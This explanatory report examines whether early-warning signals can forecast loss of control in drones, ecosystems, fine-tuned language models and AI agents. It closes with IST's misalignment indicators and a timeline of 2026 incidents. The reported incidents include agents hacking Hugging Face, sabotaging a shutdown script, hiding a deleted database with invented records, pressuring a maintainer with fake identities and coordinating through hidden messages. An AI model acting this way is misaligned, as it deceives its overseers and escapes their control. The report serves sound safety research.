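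The researchers acknowledge that the signal does not show how far the system is from the boundary or what is pushing it there, so an operator may not know how to respond. The system could also fail before AC1 changed noticeably if it was already close to instability when the operator recorded the baseline.

### Forecasting instability caused by the controller

In a July 2026 study, van Beers and colleagues applied the signal to recordings of 91 real losses of control on four other drones. In 83 of them, experimenters had deliberately spun the drone at up to 2,000 degrees per second. The motors respond with a slight delay, so the controller's corrections arrived late and made the wobble worse. The researchers counted control as lost once the drone tilted past 90 degrees. The other eight were flyaways during ordinary test flights.

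To estimate the time left before failure, their forecaster compares AC1 with healthy and failing values over several windows of different lengths. As AC1 rises, high values make up most of the shortest window first. If the 500-reading window triggers an alarm and the trend continues, the 750-reading window should trigger one 250 readings (half a second) later. The forecaster treats that last alarm as the moment of failure and shortens the forecast if the earlier alarms came closer together than expected.

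| Drone | Losses of control detected | False alarms in normal flights | Average error in the time forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataCan75 | 48 of 49 | 1 of 6 | 0.03 seconds |
| CineGo | 34 of 34 | 2 of 11 | 0.17 seconds |
| SuperKnight5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 3.1 seconds |
| DamselFly | 4 of 4 | 1 of 13 | 0.7 seconds |

In the one DataCan75 flight not counted as a detection, the alarm sounded before the spin began. The longest forecast in the study was 0.9 seconds, and the average on the DataCan75 was 0.44 seconds. The average error on that drone was small because early and late forecasts cancelled out. Individual errors had a standard deviation of about 0.5 seconds, about as long as the average forecast.

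The method transferred only partly to two other drones, the SuperKnight5 and DamselFly. The researchers tuned the forecaster on the CineGo, then gave it a healthy baseline for each new drone and, for the DamselFly, new window settings. It detected all eight flyaways, but its time forecasts were much less accurate, and an operator could not have relied on them.

A detector that merely recognised spins would also have scored well on the 83 spin cases, so there is some doubt about what the forecaster detects. The normal flights include hard manoeuvres but no comparable spins, because the researchers excluded flights in which the drone spun but crashed before tilting past 90 degrees. The flyaways are better evidence because they involved no such spin, but there were only eight of them.

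Five of the 31 normal flights (16%) had false alarms. The one on the SuperKnight5 coincided with rotor oscillations that often lead to flyaways, so it may have been a useful warning. In both drone studies, the researchers analysed the signal after the flights, so neither shows that a warning can prevent a crash.

### The record in ecology and climate

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that applied early-warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success, 3.4% reported failure, 24.7% had mixed results across several signals or datasets, and 4.8% were inconclusive. About three-quarters of the signals were based on critical slowing down.

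Dakos and colleagues warn against taking this success rate at face value. Most of the studies examined a transition that the researchers already knew had happened. Many of the systems were simple or studied in a laboratory, and journals tend to publish positive results. The success rate may also depend on the choice of signal. Of the 65 signals in the review, 44 appeared in only one paper. The least-used signals generally had positive results, while common ones such as variance and autocorrelation had results of every kind. Researchers sometimes design a signal for the system they are studying, and that signal may work less well elsewhere.

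Looking only at systems that collapsed creates a subtler problem, because a signal that usually appears before a collapse may also appear in many systems that never collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a mistake in a criminal trial. In 1968, the California Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man who matched a detailed description of the culprit. The prosecution had argued that a random innocent person would be very unlikely to match, but that doesn't mean a person who matches is unlikely to be innocent.

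A warning signal can look more reliable than it is when researchers study only the systems that changed state. Suppose that 1,000 lakes are equally stable, and ten of them turn from clear to murky after a run of bad weather. Pushing a lake that far takes several shocks in the same direction, so its readings drift and their variance rises beforehand. Suppose that this rise appears in eight of the ten murky lakes and in 99 of the 990 that stay clear. A researcher who studies only the murky lakes will report a success rate of 80%, but someone who acted on every rise would have been right in eight cases out of 107, or 7%. None of the lakes had become less stable, so even the eight apparent successes did not detect slowing down. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Boettiger and Hastings add that any unusually large fluctuation can produce the same misleading pattern,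 even if no transition follows.

A fair test has to include systems that survived. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) tested whether slowing-down signals distinguish honey bee colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. The signals were not useful as a practical warning.

Early-warning signals have had mixed results in lakes. According to the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, theory gives more reason to expect critical slowing down in shallow lakes than in any other ecosystem the review covers. In a Wisconsin experiment it describes, researchers gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish until the lake's ecosystem changed. Variance and autocorrelation rose beforehand, as predicted. This is stronger evidence than a historical record because the researchers caused the change themselves. But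 the title of a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Deb and colleagues states its conclusion: *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. The signals can work when someone steadily pushes a lake towards a known change and still be of little use for lakes in general.

Some of the difficulty in detecting slowing down is statistical. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings found that variance and similar statistics can be unreliable even when the system behaves as the theory assumes. They recommend estimating the trade-off between missed events and false alarms before relying on a signal, to check whether there are enough data to detect an approaching transition.

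### Missed transitions

Slowing down occurs only when a system loses stability gradually, so a drone that flies into a wall may have a normal AC1 until it hits. Van Beers and colleagues therefore exclude collisions and sudden faults from their method. Ecologists have recognised this limit since at least 2010, when Alan Hastings and Derin Wysham showed that some transitions happen without slowing-down signals.

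Random disturbances can also cause a failure while the recovery rate stays the same. Suppose the length of a company's review queue has a standard deviation of 20 actions, and the review software crashes when the queue is 80 actions longer than average. If hourly readings are roughly independent and follow a bell curve, each has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of reaching that level. The software will crash about once every three and a half years, without the queue recovering any more slowly beforehand.

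The two causes often combine. As a system loses stability, smaller disturbances can make it fail, so it often fails before it reaches the point where recovery would stop altogether. Slowing down may then be a sign that the risk is growing, but chance still determines when the failure happens.

### False alarms from changing disturbances

The review queue shows how far clustered disturbances can raise AC1 without any slowing. At a recovery rate of 0.5 per hour, with independent disturbances and hourly readings, its AC1 is a = 0.61. If each hour's disturbance now has a correlation of c = 0.3 with the previous hour's, AC1 becomes

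(a + c) / (1 + ac) = (0.61 + 0.3) / (1 + 0.61 × 0.3) = 0.77

The reviewers would be working just as fast as before, but an operator who still assumed that disturbances were independent would calculate a recovery rate of about 0.27 per hour and conclude that recovery had slowed by nearly half.

The Amazon rainforest may present the same problem. It has had three once-in-a-century droughts since 2005, and Dakos and colleagues note that these affect the signals. They suggest calculating the same indicators for the outside conditions. If the indicators rise for rainfall as they do for the forest, rainfall is the more likely explanation. This check requires the outside conditions to be independent of the system, but the Amazon produces some of its own rain by recycling moisture. A company could calculate AC1 for the work arriving at an agent, as long as the agent doesn't create much of that work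 itself.

### Spatial signals, flickering and timing

Comparing many places at the same moment can avoid the need for a long record. If forest plots recover more slowly from local disturbances, they will differ more from one another, and a single survey can detect this. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on a simple simulated system in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*. When neighbouring places had little influence on each other, spatial signals were still somewhat useful in systems that changed about ten times too fast for time-series signals. They also gave fewer false alarms when the system was moving away from its boundary.

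The advantage disappeared when disturbances spread across the whole area, because every place then rose and fell together. A company that compared many copies of an AI agent could have the same problem. If the copies run on the same model and receive similar instructions, they may all go wrong together, and the differences between them would stay small.

Another possible signal is flickering, in which a system briefly switches to another state and back before changing for good. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)*, a study of ancient sediments, found that the climate began to flicker more than a thousand years before it became permanently drier, with extreme events lasting 20 to 80 years. In AI oversight, a flicker would be a brief loss of control that people managed to reverse. It would be more a precursor than a measure of recovery, because the system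 would already have crossed the boundary once. Flickering doesn't precede every transition, so its absence isn't reassuring.

In systems with a regular cycle, the timing of switches between states can be a useful warning sign. Suerhoff, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical warning indicators for abrupt transitions in dynamical systems*, simulated a system that outside conditions push back and forth between two states. It switches after the push passes a threshold of 2/3. If the cycle lasts a year, a push with a maximum strength of 1 passes the threshold about seven weeks before its peak, while a push with a maximum of 0.72 passes it only about three weeks before. As the maximum falls, the switch therefore comes later in each cycle, until the push is too weak to cause one. In these simulations, the timing of the switches gave a better warning than variance or AC1.

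Researchers can also combine several indicators. *Global assessment of early warning signs that temperature could undergo regime shifts* does this because individual indicators gave conflicting results, even though theory predicts that they should behave alike near a boundary. The combined indicator identifies areas where several indicators agree, but it doesn't show what will happen there, when or why.

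### Trained classifiers

A machine-learning classifier can look for patterns that a single statistic misses. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained neural networks to recognise flickering in 4,000 simulated records, half of which contained it. They tested the networks on six simulated systems with different equations. To make the test difficult, they used comparison cases in which the disturbances temporarily increased but no transition was approaching.

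Variance rose in both the flickering and the comparison records, so it barely distinguished them. For most of the systems, the probability that it ranked a flickering record above a comparison record was close to 0.5. The 0.59 and 0.76 in the drone experiment are the same measure. The networks did much better on all six systems, so they had learned something that transferred to new equations. But each system was still a simulation of a single variable.

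On real data, the networks detected flickering in three of five records: the climate record and two of the four records of dormouse body temperature before hibernation. The researchers present the two misses partly as evidence that the method avoids false positives, but they also say both records contain flickering that the networks failed to detect. A transition occurred in all five records, so the test gives no false-alarm rate for real data.

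Classifiers have been less successful on drones. An earlier group trained four types of neural network on recordings from the DataCan75. Van Beers and colleagues compared these networks with the forecaster based on AC1 on the same drone. The networks raised an alarm too early, before the dangerous spin had begun, in 6 to 32 of the 49 flights, depending on the type. The forecaster did so in one flight, though it gave shorter warnings. Van Beers and colleagues also describe the networks' ability to generalise as unsatisfactory.

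Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues suspect that their networks missed two dormice because the training data contained nothing like the spacing between those animals' temperature spikes. A classifier trained on simulated AI agents could fail in a similar way if a real agent lost stability in a pattern that the simulations never produced.

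## Testing for early-warning signals in language models

It is easy to confuse whether a language model's behaviour changes abruptly with whether anything measurable changes first. Operators need an earlier sign, because without one an abrupt change leaves them no time to respond. Researchers have studied abrupt changes during training, while agents carry out tasks, and within single conversations.

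### Misalignment during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of insecure computer code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code and expressed goals such as taking over the world. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on one narrow task leads to bad behaviour in many others.

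In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the point in training at which emergent misalignment appears. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and a separate model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. Any fine-tuning can make a model slightly worse, so they counted only the gap between the two copies as emergent misalignment. One sentence was about what the model would do if someone it trusted betrayed it. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code would end the friendship, while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

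Of 12 open models, two became misaligned in both of their training runs and three in only one, for a total of seven misaligned runs. For each of these runs, the researchers found the last checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) at which the gap was not statistically significant. They did the same for truthfulness, using the TruthfulQA questions.

| Model and run | Last step without detectable misalignment | Insecure coding skill learned by then | Last step without detectable loss of truthfulness |
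|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% | 3 |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% | No loss detected |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% | 36 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% | No loss detected |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% | 32 |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before misalignment became detectable. In five of the seven runs, a developer could have stopped training when the model had at least 90% of the skill and no detectable misalignment.

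It is less clear that the change was abrupt. In the first DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the gap stayed near zero until step 8 and then widened sharply. But Schreiber and Goldstein report saving a checkpoint every five steps, or 640 training examples, so a gradual change over a few hundred examples would look like a jump. The misalignment steps in the table are all multiples of four, which doesn't match that interval, so the exact timing is uncertain. The significance test also makes the onset hard to place. At the end of training, a gap of 1.34 points was not significant in one run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, but a gap of 1.00 was significant in Qwen3-30B-Base, so a checkpoint that counts as safe may already have a sizeable gap.

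The study also did not find a reliable warning. Models usually learned the task before becoming misaligned, but several models that never became misaligned learned it just as completely. The timing of misalignment also depends on the subject of the fine-tuning data. When the researchers fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, after only 38.6% progress on average.

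The table doesn't support using a fall in truthfulness as an early warning of misalignment. Of the five runs that showed both problems, truthfulness fell earlier in one, at the same checkpoint in another and later in the other three. An earlier fall would fit Schreiber and Goldstein's argument that the behaviours closest to the training task degrade first, since they consider truthfulness closer to insecure coding than general alignment is.

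They also cite a method that compares the changes in a model's weights with a known direction of misalignment, which could detect the problem without behavioural tests. The evidence for it so far comes from models of about 7 billion parameters, while the two models that became misaligned in both runs have more than 200 billion. Outsiders can't use either approach on closed models such as GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the finished model.

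### The search for an internal transition

Edward Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp internal transition as a model became misaligned. If that transition were reliable, developers could watch for it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the transition by fine-tuning one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on good and bad financial advice in alternating phases.

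Their fine-tuning left the original model unchanged and trained a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's numbers form a vector v, which moves as training proceeds. To detect a sudden turn at step t, the researchers calculated the cosine of the angle between two differences:

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The cosine is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, because the two differences then point in opposite directions. It is 0 for a right-angled turn and +1 for a complete reversal.

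The cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike didn't match the rise in misaligned answers and didn't recur in later phases. The size of the training updates was no more consistent. The model's behaviour became misaligned without a dependable internal sign. This result covers one fairly small model and a few internal measures, and other measures might work better. It doesn't conflict with the timing results of Schreiber and Goldstein, who measured only behaviour.

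Rao and colleagues also found that differences in answer length can distort tests of recovery. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to realign the model, which then resisted further bad training. But the good answers in the training data were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again.

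### Agents that lose track of their surroundings

An agent on a long task has to keep track of what has changed, such as which files it has moved or which payments have gone through. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) tested whether agents suddenly fail when they have too much to track. They built three simulated environments, in which the agent either moves objects between rooms and containers, finds its way through rooms with locked doors, or runs software tools that need one another's output. They varied the number of items to track and the number of conditions each action depends on, with 100 runs for each of 16 combinations.

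In the object-moving puzzle, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five items and never with 20 or more. A finer scan with the simplest conditions showed that its success collapsed at about 14 items. The same procedure gave about 19 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o collapsed before the smaller GPT-4o mini, although Song and Cai write that stronger models collapse later. An operator therefore couldn't have predicted the collapse point from general capability alone. The collapse point also depended on the environment. In the navigation task, the number of conditions mattered about as much as the number of items, and in the tool task success fell at lower loads.

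A gradual build-up of errors can produce a sharp drop in success, although Song and Cai argue that such a drop counts against a build-up. If a task needs 40 correct steps in a row, an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish 82% of its tasks. If its accuracy per step falls to 95%, it will finish only 13%. The main experiment also doubled the number of items at each level, so a fairly gradual decline could look sudden. In addition, the researchers chose the puzzle for their main tests partly because success had dropped sharply in a pilot.

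The stronger result concerns whether the agent's beliefs or its actions fail first. At every step, the agent wrote down what it believed about its surroundings, and the researchers compared this with the true state. They counted the beliefs as having failed once average agreement over the last few steps fell below 50%. In runs that collapsed, they compared the time of this failure with the time of the agent's first invalid action, such as trying to use an object that wasn't there.

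The picture failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of these runs, depending on the model and environment. In nearly all the others, both happened at the same step. The median lead was two steps in every setting. For Claude Haiku 4.5 on the puzzle, average agreement fell from 84% three steps before the first invalid action to 68%, then 51%, and finally 39%.

This change is measurable and precedes the failure, but only by two steps, which gives the operator one minute if the agent acts every 30 seconds. The analysis also covers only runs that collapsed, so it doesn't show how often agreement falls below 50% in runs that succeed. To measure agreement outside a simulation, the operator would need an independent record of the truth, which many tasks lack. A company could, for example, compare the invoices its agent has marked as paid with the bank's ledger.

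The failure in these experiments is also a failure of competence, and an agent that loses track of a puzzle is still easy to stop. Such failures matter for loss of control because an agent with a false picture of its situation may take an unauthorised action without harmful intent, such as deleting a database it believes is a copy.

### A formula for tipping within a conversation

A chatbot can also give several acceptable answers and then a harmful one. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) proposes a formula for when this happens. The paper, peer-reviewed and published in *Patterns*, builds on an earlier formula in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025).

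They reduce the model to a single attention head, the component that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. They represent content as vectors, with A for the prompt, B for good output and D for bad output. The dot product of two vectors, such as A·B, measures how strongly they match. The attention head combines all the text so far into one context vector, and the model continues with whichever of B or D matches it better.

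After n good outputs, the advantage of another good output over a bad one is proportional to

(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B/T) − n × (B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)

where T is a constant set by the model's design. The first part is the prompt's pull towards good output. The second comes from the good outputs themselves. If B·D is larger than B·B, good output matches bad content better than it matches more good content, so every good answer reduces the advantage. The tipping point n* is the value of n at which nothing is left, rounded up to a whole number:

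n* = [(A·B − A·D) × e^(A·B/T)] / [(B·D − B·B) × e^(B·B/T)]

Suppose A·B is 0.5, A·D is 0.2, B·B is 0.6, B·D is 0.7 and T is 1. The advantage starts at 0.49 and falls by 0.18 with each good output, to 0.31, 0.13 and then −0.05. The formula gives 2.7, which rounds up to 3, so the model produces three good outputs before a bad one. If A·D were larger than A·B, the first output would be bad. If B·B were larger than B·D, the model would keep producing good outputs. Other content in the conversation adds its own terms, so content that resembles D makes the tipping point come sooner.

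The formula therefore gives a margin, counted in outputs, and doesn't involve slower recovery. A monitor could update this margin with little computation as the conversation continues, if someone has defined good and bad output for the topic and can read the model's internal vectors.

In the February preprint, Johnson and Huo tested the formula on six small versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, EleutherAI's Pythia and Meta's OPT, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. They report that it was right in 16 of 18 combinations of model and prompt. A rule that always predicts an immediate bad answer was right in 13. Even if the formula got all of those 13 right, three extra successes could easily be luck (p = 0.25). Johnson and Huo's p-values are much smaller because their tests compare the results with a coin toss. The answer was bad from the start in those 13 cases, so at most five left any time for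 a warning.

Two cases also showed a limit of the method. The vectors did not distinguish "The Earth is not flat" from the bad answer, which has similar wording but the opposite meaning.

Accounts of the published version differ on its results. Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue* reports success in 19 of 21 cases across seven small, older models, while Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue* gives 18 of 19. A follow-up, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), reports that a version of the theory agrees well with the behavior of models of up to 12 billion parameters.

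In Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*, Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, said the approach was "like explaining a whole car by studying one spark plug". He objected that the simplified model can't represent safety training, that the tests used old and basic models, and that the results were not significant evidence for the conclusions. Johnson replied that the open models share their basic design with the leading systems, and that he and Huo had used models with billions of parameters.

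Xing's point about safety training is the most important for early warning. The preprint accepts that such training could separate good and bad content so far that a model never tips on a given topic, but argues that a new topic or a hostile prompt could make tipping possible again. That is plausible, but the six models don't test it. The preprint's evidence on a commercial model comes from a Center for Countering Digital Hate study, which found harmful content in 53% of 1,200 ChatGPT-4o responses. Johnson and Huo show that the patterns in those responses are compatible with the formula, but they couldn't calculate n* without access to the model's internal vectors. Researchers could run a direct test on an open model with safety training.

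### Switching between modes of reasoning

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, treat a model's step-by-step reasoning as movement between a few modes, or regimes. They recorded the internal states of eight models after each sentence, collecting about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions, and reduced each state to 40 numbers. Within a regime, the next state depends on the current one through a fixed linear equation plus noise, a many-variable version of the equation behind AC1. The model can switch regimes between sentences. With four regimes, this description accounted for about 68% of the variation in the next state, compared with 51% for a single equation.

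They then tested it on a kind of failure. Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reasoned through about 3,000 sequences of roughly 50 sentences on 12 misinformation topics, and in some sequences the researchers inserted misleading prompts. After each sentence, they asked the model whether the false claim was true and turned its answer into a belief score:

P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)]

Most sequences either stayed near 0 or moved sharply towards 1, which is evidence of abrupt change. A version with three regimes (factual, transitional and misinformed) predicted whether the final score would be above 0.5, with 88% accuracy for Llama-2-70B and 85% for Gemma-7B-IT. The simpler methods were 52% to 68% accurate according to the paper's table, but 62% to 78% according to its text.

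These figures don't give a lead time, because Carson and Reisizadeh report one accuracy for each model and not how accuracy changes over a sequence. The shifts also followed prompts that the researchers had inserted, so the test mainly measures how a model responds to those prompts. It doesn't show that warning signs appear before a model changes on its own.

In their model, a warning is possible only if the transitional regime comes first. The chance of a switch depends on the current regime and not on how long it has lasted, so it stays constant while the language model is reasoning factually. If a language model in the transitional regime had an 80% chance of staying there after each sentence, it would stay for 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 sentences on average, and that would be the typical lead time. The equation for each regime also implies a recovery rate, but that rate is constant by assumption.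 The simulations therefore can't show whether recovery slows before a switch, even though they reproduce the autocorrelation in the real data.

### Designing a slowing-down test

None of these experiments measures whether frontier models, or the people overseeing them, recover more slowly from disturbances as they approach failure. A proper test would disturb the system, measure how quickly it recovers, and repeat this at several distances from a known failure point to see whether recovery slows before failure begins.

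The object-moving puzzle is a convenient place to start because Song and Cai have already located its failure points. Researchers could run two copies of an agent on the same task and change one entry in the first copy's notes so that it places a key in the wrong room. An agent has no resting state of its own, so the second copy would serve as the baseline. The recovery rate is how quickly the first copy's accuracy returns to that of the second. Two undisturbed copies will also diverge by chance, so researchers would need to measure that divergence and allow for it.

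They would repeat this with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 items, all below the roughly 14 at which Claude Haiku 4.5 collapses. Slower recovery at 12 items wouldn't by itself show that the agent was close to failure, since a longer list of notes takes longer to check. Comparing models would be a better test. If slower recovery is a sign of approaching failure, it should begin at fewer items in Llama-3 70B, which collapses at about 10, than in GPT-4o mini, which collapses at about 19.

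The same method could be used across training checkpoints. The disturbance would be one misleading sentence in a conversation, and the belief score would measure its effect. Each disturbed conversation would need a partner with a neutral sentence of the same length, to avoid the problem that Rao and colleagues found. Let x be the difference in belief score between the two. If x falls from 0.40 to 0.15 over five sentences, the recovery rate is

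λ = ln(0.40 / 0.15) / 5 = 0.20 per sentence

If x falls only to 0.27 at a later checkpoint, λ is 0.08. With 400 pairs of conversations at each checkpoint and a standard deviation of 0.2 between pairs, the standard error of λ would be about 0.014 at the earlier checkpoint and 0.009 at the later one, so the slowing would be clear.

Researchers would have to define the failure point in advance, for example as the first checkpoint at which 5% of answers are misaligned. They should save a checkpoint at every step, because five-step intervals could hide the order of events. They could use the copy trained on secure code to check whether recovery slows during any fine-tuning, and the models that never become misaligned to estimate the false-alarm rate. For 43 steps and two copies, the test needs 34,400 pairs of conversations per run, which is feasible given that Schreiber and Goldstein evaluated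 more than a million responses.

One such study would still leave wide uncertainty about the detection and false-alarm rates. Schreiber and Goldstein had usable data from 23 runs, seven of which became misaligned. If recovery slowed before misalignment in all seven, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would still extend down to 59%. If it slowed in none of the other 16, the interval for the false-alarm rate would still extend up to 21%.

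To test human oversight, a company could repeat the review-queue test with harmless actions at increasing workloads and run stop drills at each one. The failure point would be the workload at which reviewers first miss the deadline. If the queue starts to recover more slowly at a lower workload, the difference between the two is how much the workload can still grow after the warning before reviewers miss the deadline.

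## Using incidents as warnings

Even a company that has never run a stop drill has records of what its agents have done, and some of these contain precursors to loss of control. Precursors occur in real operation or in tests that got out of control, so they don't depend on an experimenter's scenario. But they are awkward evidence, because people often discover them months late and the number found depends on how hard anyone looked.

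### The seven indicators

IST's method comes from military intelligence. During the Cold War, US analysts listed the preparations an enemy would make before attacking, such as deploying forces, and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do the same for AI. They list seven indicators and count a documented case of one as an indication, whether it happened in a laboratory or in ordinary use.

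| Indicator | Behaviour to watch for | Indication documented by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply | A model overwrote its new instructions with its existing goals |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target the 2% of users open to manipulation and behaved well with the rest |
| Deception | Creating false beliefs in people | A coding agent that had deleted a live database invented over 4,000 user records to hide it |
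| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what is allowed | None assigned |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent trained to collect coins ignored them and ran to the end of the level, where they used to be |
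| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment during deployment | Safety-tuned models may lose alignment over repeated deployments |

In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues described 11 kinds of indication but assigned none of them to unauthorised resource acquisition, one of the seven categories on their list. Six months later, it was the only indicator common to all the incidents IST examined, so the lack of documented cases in February should not have been reassuring. The list deserves only limited credit for including this category, because its categories are broad enough to cover most ways an agent could misbehave.

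The categories also overlap. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues class the database case as deception, self-preservation and scheming, but someone else could call it a mistake followed by a cover-up and count only one indicator. This can change the warning level, which depends partly on how many indicators a case shows.

### Applying the warning levels

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
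| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings that converge on one indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system; or behaviour that is becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
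| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; or a system that has pursued misaligned objectives on its own, with effects cascading across connected systems |

In February, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no position on the current level. On 6 August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the summer's incidents at Level 2. The incidents were the Hugging Face attack, three breaches by Anthropic's Claude models, and the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber tests. In the most serious AISI case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used invented online identities to pressure its maintainer, who recognised the attempt and refused.

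The wording of the levels also allows other classifications. All of these agents were being evaluated, so the incidents belong at Level 1 if "production" describes where the agent is running. IST treats them as production incidents because the agents reached real systems.

The case for Level 3 is stronger. IST found two indicators in the Hugging Face attack, which meets one of the Level 3 criteria. IST also reports that earlier OpenAI models gave up when they met the same obstacle, which suggests growing capability, another Level 3 criterion.

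IST found three indicators in the AISI case (unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation), but it is unclear whether that case reaches Level 4. Semicolons separate the first four Level 4 criteria, so a case might have to meet just one of them or all four. If one is enough, the world had already reached Level 4 in 2025. The database deletion involved three indicators, as well as concealment and measurable harm, although people quickly contained the incident.

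Anyone using the scale should therefore decide in advance whether one criterion is enough and what counts as production, and publish the facts behind each verdict. Even then, the levels apply to events that have already happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by Level 4, such systems may already be in use at scale.

### When incidents happened and when people found out

The dates below come mainly from the companies' own accounts.

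| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breach found in a later scan | January 2026 | August or later | September |
| Three Claude breaches | Earliest in April | Late July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face attack | 11–13 July | By Hugging Face that week; by OpenAI on 20 July | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July |
| AISI test runs | Before 4 August | Before 4 August | 4 August |
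| OpenAI agent reaching an outside chatbot during training | 20 September | Within minutes | By 25 September |

The earliest of the incidents up to July was the last to be discovered. Anthropic began looking for breaches in response to the Hugging Face attack and found three. Its first scan missed a set of transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic later reported that they contained a fourth breach, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

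A chart of incidents by disclosure date would therefore show a surge between July and September, although the events began in January. A chart by date of occurrence would instead make the most recent months look quiet because, with delays of three to eight months, nobody has yet found what happened in them.

OpenAI also needed Hugging Face's help to recognise that its own agents had carried out the intrusion. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, four days after the main intrusion, to ask whether its data was safe. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents three days later, when its responders found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI with much of the detection. A victim with weaker defences might not have noticed the intrusion,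 so the table is probably missing incidents that nobody has found.

A developer can detect an incident quickly and still respond slowly. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company detected the September escape within minutes but that the training run continued for another two hours, until human reviewers intervened (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). The complaint also lists incidents involving Australian government websites. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that agents accessed a foreign government's databases containing health information. No court has tested these claims.

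### Precursors before 11 July

OpenAI's agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Several smaller failures preceded this, and people at OpenAI knew about some of them.

| Date | What had happened | Who knew before 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| January and April | Claude models had breached outside organisations during tests | Nobody had identified the breaches |
| 8 May | An OpenAI agent with an impossible task had tried and failed to reach the internet | OpenAI reports no detection at the time |
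| 12 May | An agent had left a message for other agents on a shared internal service | An internal team saw similar messages in late May |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw cases of this in late May |
| 26 June | Agents had gained administrator access to the shared service | Incident responders, from 5 July |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool had raised an alert about agents probing the network | On-call staff, who advised that the test could continue |
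| 4 July | Heavy agent activity had made the service unavailable | Incident responders, from 5 July |
| 8 July | Agents had regained internet access and rebuilt their message board | OpenAI reports no detection until 19 July |

The late-May observations came about 46 days before the attack on Hugging Face's servers, the June alert 14 days before, and the July outage a week before. Each left OpenAI enough time to act. After another alert on 19 July, its responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. That was too slow to protect OpenAI's own systems, because in those hours the agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. But an equally fast response to the 27 June alert would have stopped that test run two weeks before the attack.

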